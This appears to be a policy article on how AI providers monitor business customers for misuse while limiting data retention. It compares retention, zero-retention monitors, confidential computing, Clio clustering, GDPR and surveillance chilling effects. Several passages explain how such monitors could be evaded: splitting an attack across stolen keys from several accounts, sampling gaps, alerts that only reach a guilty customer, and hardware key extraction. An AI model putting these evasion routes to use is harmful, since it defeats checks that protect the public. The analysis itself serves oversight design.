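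Many customers still objected. Anthropic later explained that businesses may have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts if they let another company store their data. Some businesses also have to follow strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the necessary clearance. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the storage as a violation of European data protection law. That seems too strong, because the law restricts retention but allows a company to keep data it needs for a legitimate purpose.

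Some customers chose not to use the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles they haven't seen before, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. In a risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that the retention rule might hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that Anthropic nevertheless called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

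On August 19, OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It looks for patterns across a customer's requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to them. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some attacks are visible only across several interactions, but disagreed about who should hold the evidence. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that no system can detect behavior over time without retaining some information.

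Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. For those customers, it gave up the kind of monitoring it had called essential. The risk may have been reasonable because it knew who these companies were, but a thief using their stolen credentials would also have avoided that monitoring.

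The public beta followed in November. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and OpenAI's developer documentation now refers customers to it.

### Where the data goes

The three arrangements differ mainly in who holds the text and who looks at an alert.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
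| Who controls the keys | The provider, or eligible customers | The customer | The customer |
| What reads the text | Automated systems, and staff after a flag | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer, with a limited signal to OpenAI | The customer |
| Who investigates | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |

The table shows the most private version of Anthropic's system. Storage in the customer's cloud, customer-controlled keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a customer may choose only some of them.

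Suppose an intruder steals a bank's access key and spends two weeks using it to plan a break-in elsewhere. Under Private Safety Processing, this would happen:

1. OpenAI's existing filters check each request separately and find nothing.
2. The prompts and replies go to storage that the bank controls.
3. OpenAI's automated system reads related requests together and detects a possible cyberattack.
4. The bank receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only its category and severity.
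5. The bank looks through its records and finds that none of its employees sent the requests.
6. OpenAI decides from the signal whether to restrict the account. The bank can share some of the text if it wants to explain or appeal.

When a bank uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its prompts and replies go to its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of recent traffic. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when the system detects something, it creates a Safety Case that contains no prompts or replies. The bank's security team can load the Safety Case into the software it uses for other alerts. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, and the data stays in the provider's environment.

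Both systems should work well against this intruder, because the bank wants to find the thief and can check who sent what.

The added privacy makes the service less convenient. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists several features that stop working under the new arrangement, including batch processing, which handles large numbers of requests in the background. Customers also pay for the storage.

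Both companies make exceptions. OpenAI retains images that may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them. Under its documentation, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. If that exception also covers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it weakens the promise that the customer holds the only copy.

### What the new systems leave open

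Even if staff can't read conversations, the provider's software has to decrypt them to process them, so customers have to trust that it does only what the provider has promised. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two systems, before the beta, neither company had published an independent audit.

An attack that uses several customers' accounts is harder to catch. Suppose a thief has stolen API keys from three companies and sends two of a task's six fragments through each company's account. The text is then in three stores, each with its own encryption keys. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, but a category and a severity from each customer would rarely be enough to show that the requests belong together. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described a way to compare text held by different customers. If Amazon or Google runs the monitor, Anthropic may have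 even less to compare.

If the customer is the attacker, an alert sent only to the customer would warn the suspect and nobody else. OpenAI's design deals with this better, because the company also receives a signal and can act on it. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read the requests that its classifiers flag. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, so a dishonest customer could stop the misuse before the review starts. In its announcement, Anthropic says that flags go directly to customers but doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores them. Both companies limit these arrangements to approved businesses, which should keep out many attackers, but not those who use a real company's account.

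OpenAI's documentation also describes a version in which the company holds the encrypted text itself. For at least one of its services, it may retain flagged content and a sample of other requests. If it kept only those, it would miss most fragments that look harmless. With a 10 percent sample, for example, the chance of keeping all six fragments of an attack would be one in a million. (The percentage is illustrative.)

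Appeals also become harder. A law firm's best evidence that a flag was wrong is the conversation itself, which may be confidential. The firm may have to choose between breaking its clients' confidence and accepting the restriction. If it shares nothing, OpenAI can base its decision only on the flag's category and severity.

Gogia says that zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer. At the false-positive rate that Brown and colleagues measured, a hypothetical company with 10,000 conversations a day would get about 147 false alarms daily. A large bank might be able to investigate that many, but a small company probably couldn't. Employees' privacy may also suffer, because the alerts go to their employer.

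Neither system covers individual users. Private Safety Processing excludes ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic keeps the conversations of people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. People who ask a chatbot about an illness or a divorce therefore get weaker privacy protection than a bank's programmers. This difference reflects customers' bargaining power more than their need for privacy. It has some security justification, since consumer accounts are easier to open anonymously, but a provider could still store consumers' conversations so that only automated systems can read them until one of those systems flags a problem.

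### Letting a program read what people cannot

Confidential computing could give customers better evidence than a promise. It uses processors that can run a program in an encrypted area of memory, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A provider could use it for monitoring as follows:

1. The processor loads the monitor into the protected area.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key built into the chip.
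3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved monitor.
4. If they match, it sends the key for decrypting the conversations.
5. The monitor reads the conversations inside the protected area and releases only an alert.

The second and third steps are called remote attestation. *OpenPcc* (2026) applies it to running AI models and shows that it works on hardware anyone can buy. Its open-source prototype uses Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics chips, and checks both because a model's data passes through them. It also keeps a tamper-proof public record of the software.

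Attestation proves which program ran but not whether the program is trustworthy. Customers could check that by reading the code, but publishing a misuse monitor's code would help attackers evade it. An independent auditor could instead inspect the code and publish only its fingerprint. The auditor would have to repeat this after every update, because any change to the code changes the fingerprint.

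The hardware is also vulnerable. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from such processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most hackers lack but the company that owns the data center has.

Engineers also can no longer examine a false alarm to find its cause. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work in this area, Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

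The same technique could help detect attacks spread over several customers. For example, three companies could each send their keys to one approved program, which would compare their records and report only suspicious matches. Each company would have to agree, and a reported match would still reveal something about the others' activity.

### Keeping groups or scores instead of text

A provider can also study how people use its models without looking at individuals. Anthropic built Clio to do this, as described in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024). A model first extracts the general topic of each conversation. Clio then groups similar conversations by their embeddings, and another model describes each group, leaving out private details. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations before anyone sees the results, and a final check removes descriptions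 that might still identify someone.

In 2024, Clio revealed a coordinated network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam meant to manipulate search results. The pattern across the accounts broke the rules, although no single conversation did.

A decomposition attack is usually much smaller. If Clio dropped every group with fewer than 50 users, for example, it would drop a group of six accounts with one fragment each. If those six were grouped with many honest users instead, the group's description would cover what most of its members were doing. A minimum group size therefore protects individuals' privacy but also hides small groups of attackers. To ban the spammers, Anthropic also had to trace the group back to individual accounts, which means giving up some of the anonymity. Clio is therefore better suited to discovering new kinds of misuse than to scoring users.

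A provider can instead store only risk scores, without the conversations. Anthropic already does something like this with its safety classifier results for customers with zero data retention. But the provider then can't reassess old conversations with a better classifier, or use the scores to find out that two accounts asked about the same server.

A reasonable compromise would be to delete conversation text after a short time, keep a score and a general subject label for longer, and gradually lower the score if there is no further suspicious activity. Before banning someone because of an old score, the provider should have to find recent evidence that the user can respond to. Some slow attackers would escape detection, but users would not lose their accounts because of a score that no one could explain.

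### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't forbid risk scores, but Article 5 requires companies to collect personal data for specific purposes, limit it to what is necessary for those purposes and keep it in identifiable form no longer than they need it. An AI provider that stores every conversation for 30 days should therefore be able to show that a shorter period, or less detailed records, wouldn't work nearly as well. This is harder to show for a policy that lets staff read the text, because Private Safety Processing exists.

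Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or authorized by law. A company that relies on the contract exception must still let the person get a human review, give their view and contest the decision. One refused reply is probably not serious enough to count, but a ban that cut off a programmer's income might be.

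The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this article broadly in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative report from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people might have no way to get their score explained, because the lender couldn't explain it and the agency wouldn't have to.

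Risk scores for AI users could create the same gap. Under the new systems, the provider's software raises an alert and the customer decides how to respond. If an employer fired people mainly because of such alerts, a court might treat the alert itself as the decision. But the ruling concerned credit, and no court seems to have applied it to AI misuse monitoring.

Adding a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer actually makes the decision. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber drivers lost their accounts after the company's systems detected signs of fraud.

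Properly reviewing all 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would take 950,000 hours, or about 1,000 full-time employees, assuming an illustrative five minutes per account. (The GDPR wouldn't cover all of these accounts.) Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would take about 37 employees. It therefore makes sense to review appeals first, as long as people know they can appeal.

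### Banks have a duty to monitor

Banks have a stronger legal basis for watching their customers, because American and European law requires them to look for suspicious transactions and report them. They generally keep the relevant records for at least five years, and American law protects them from being sued over their reports. Under the GDPR, a legal duty is a sufficient basis for processing the data it requires.

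AI providers have no closely comparable legal duty to monitor users. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to score individual users. The American law on child sexual abuse material requires online services to report what they find, but explicitly doesn't require them to monitor anyone. Providers in Europe therefore have to justify scoring mainly by their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of users. The GDPR's introduction names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and preventing cyberattacks is a similar aim. But users can object to this kind of processing, and the provider then needs compelling reasons to continue.

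A legal duty would make the rules clearer and could limit what providers keep. It could also encourage them to report too much, as American banks seem to do, because companies are rarely punished for unnecessary reports.

### The case against watching everyone

The main civil-liberties objection is that user-level monitoring treats everyone as a suspect. Police normally need grounds for suspicion before they search someone's papers, but a monitor scans millions of people's conversations to look for such grounds. People also tell chatbots things they would never write in a payment form.

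Risk scoring across sessions builds up a record of each user, which someone else may later demand. Defenders can reply that the provider's computers have to process every message anyway and that nobody is embarrassed when a program reads one. This is a fair defense of a filter that discards each message at once, but a much weaker one of a system that keeps records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled that a bank customer had no constitutional privacy interest in records that his bank kept under the money-laundering rules. The court limited this principle for phone location data in 2018, and how far the principle applies to conversations with AI is unclear.

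A record can also be used for new purposes. A monitor that can find people planning a cyberattack could, with different instructions, find people planning a protest or a strike. Encrypting a business customer's data with that customer's own keys makes this harder, but a government could still pressure the company that writes the monitor's instructions.

People may also stop asking legitimate questions because they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least 20 percent after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the revelations, and found that people searched less often for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government.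 Outside the United States, searches on sensitive personal subjects also fell.

These studies are good evidence that surveillance can change what people look up, though other events in 2013 may have contributed. An AI company's monitoring could have a smaller effect, because a company can't imprison anyone, or a larger one, because chats are more personal than searches. People would be most likely to ask less about security, infectious disease and extremism, even though many have good reasons to ask. A provider could measure the effect by announcing a new monitoring policy in some countries a few months before others and comparing how often people ask about those subjects.
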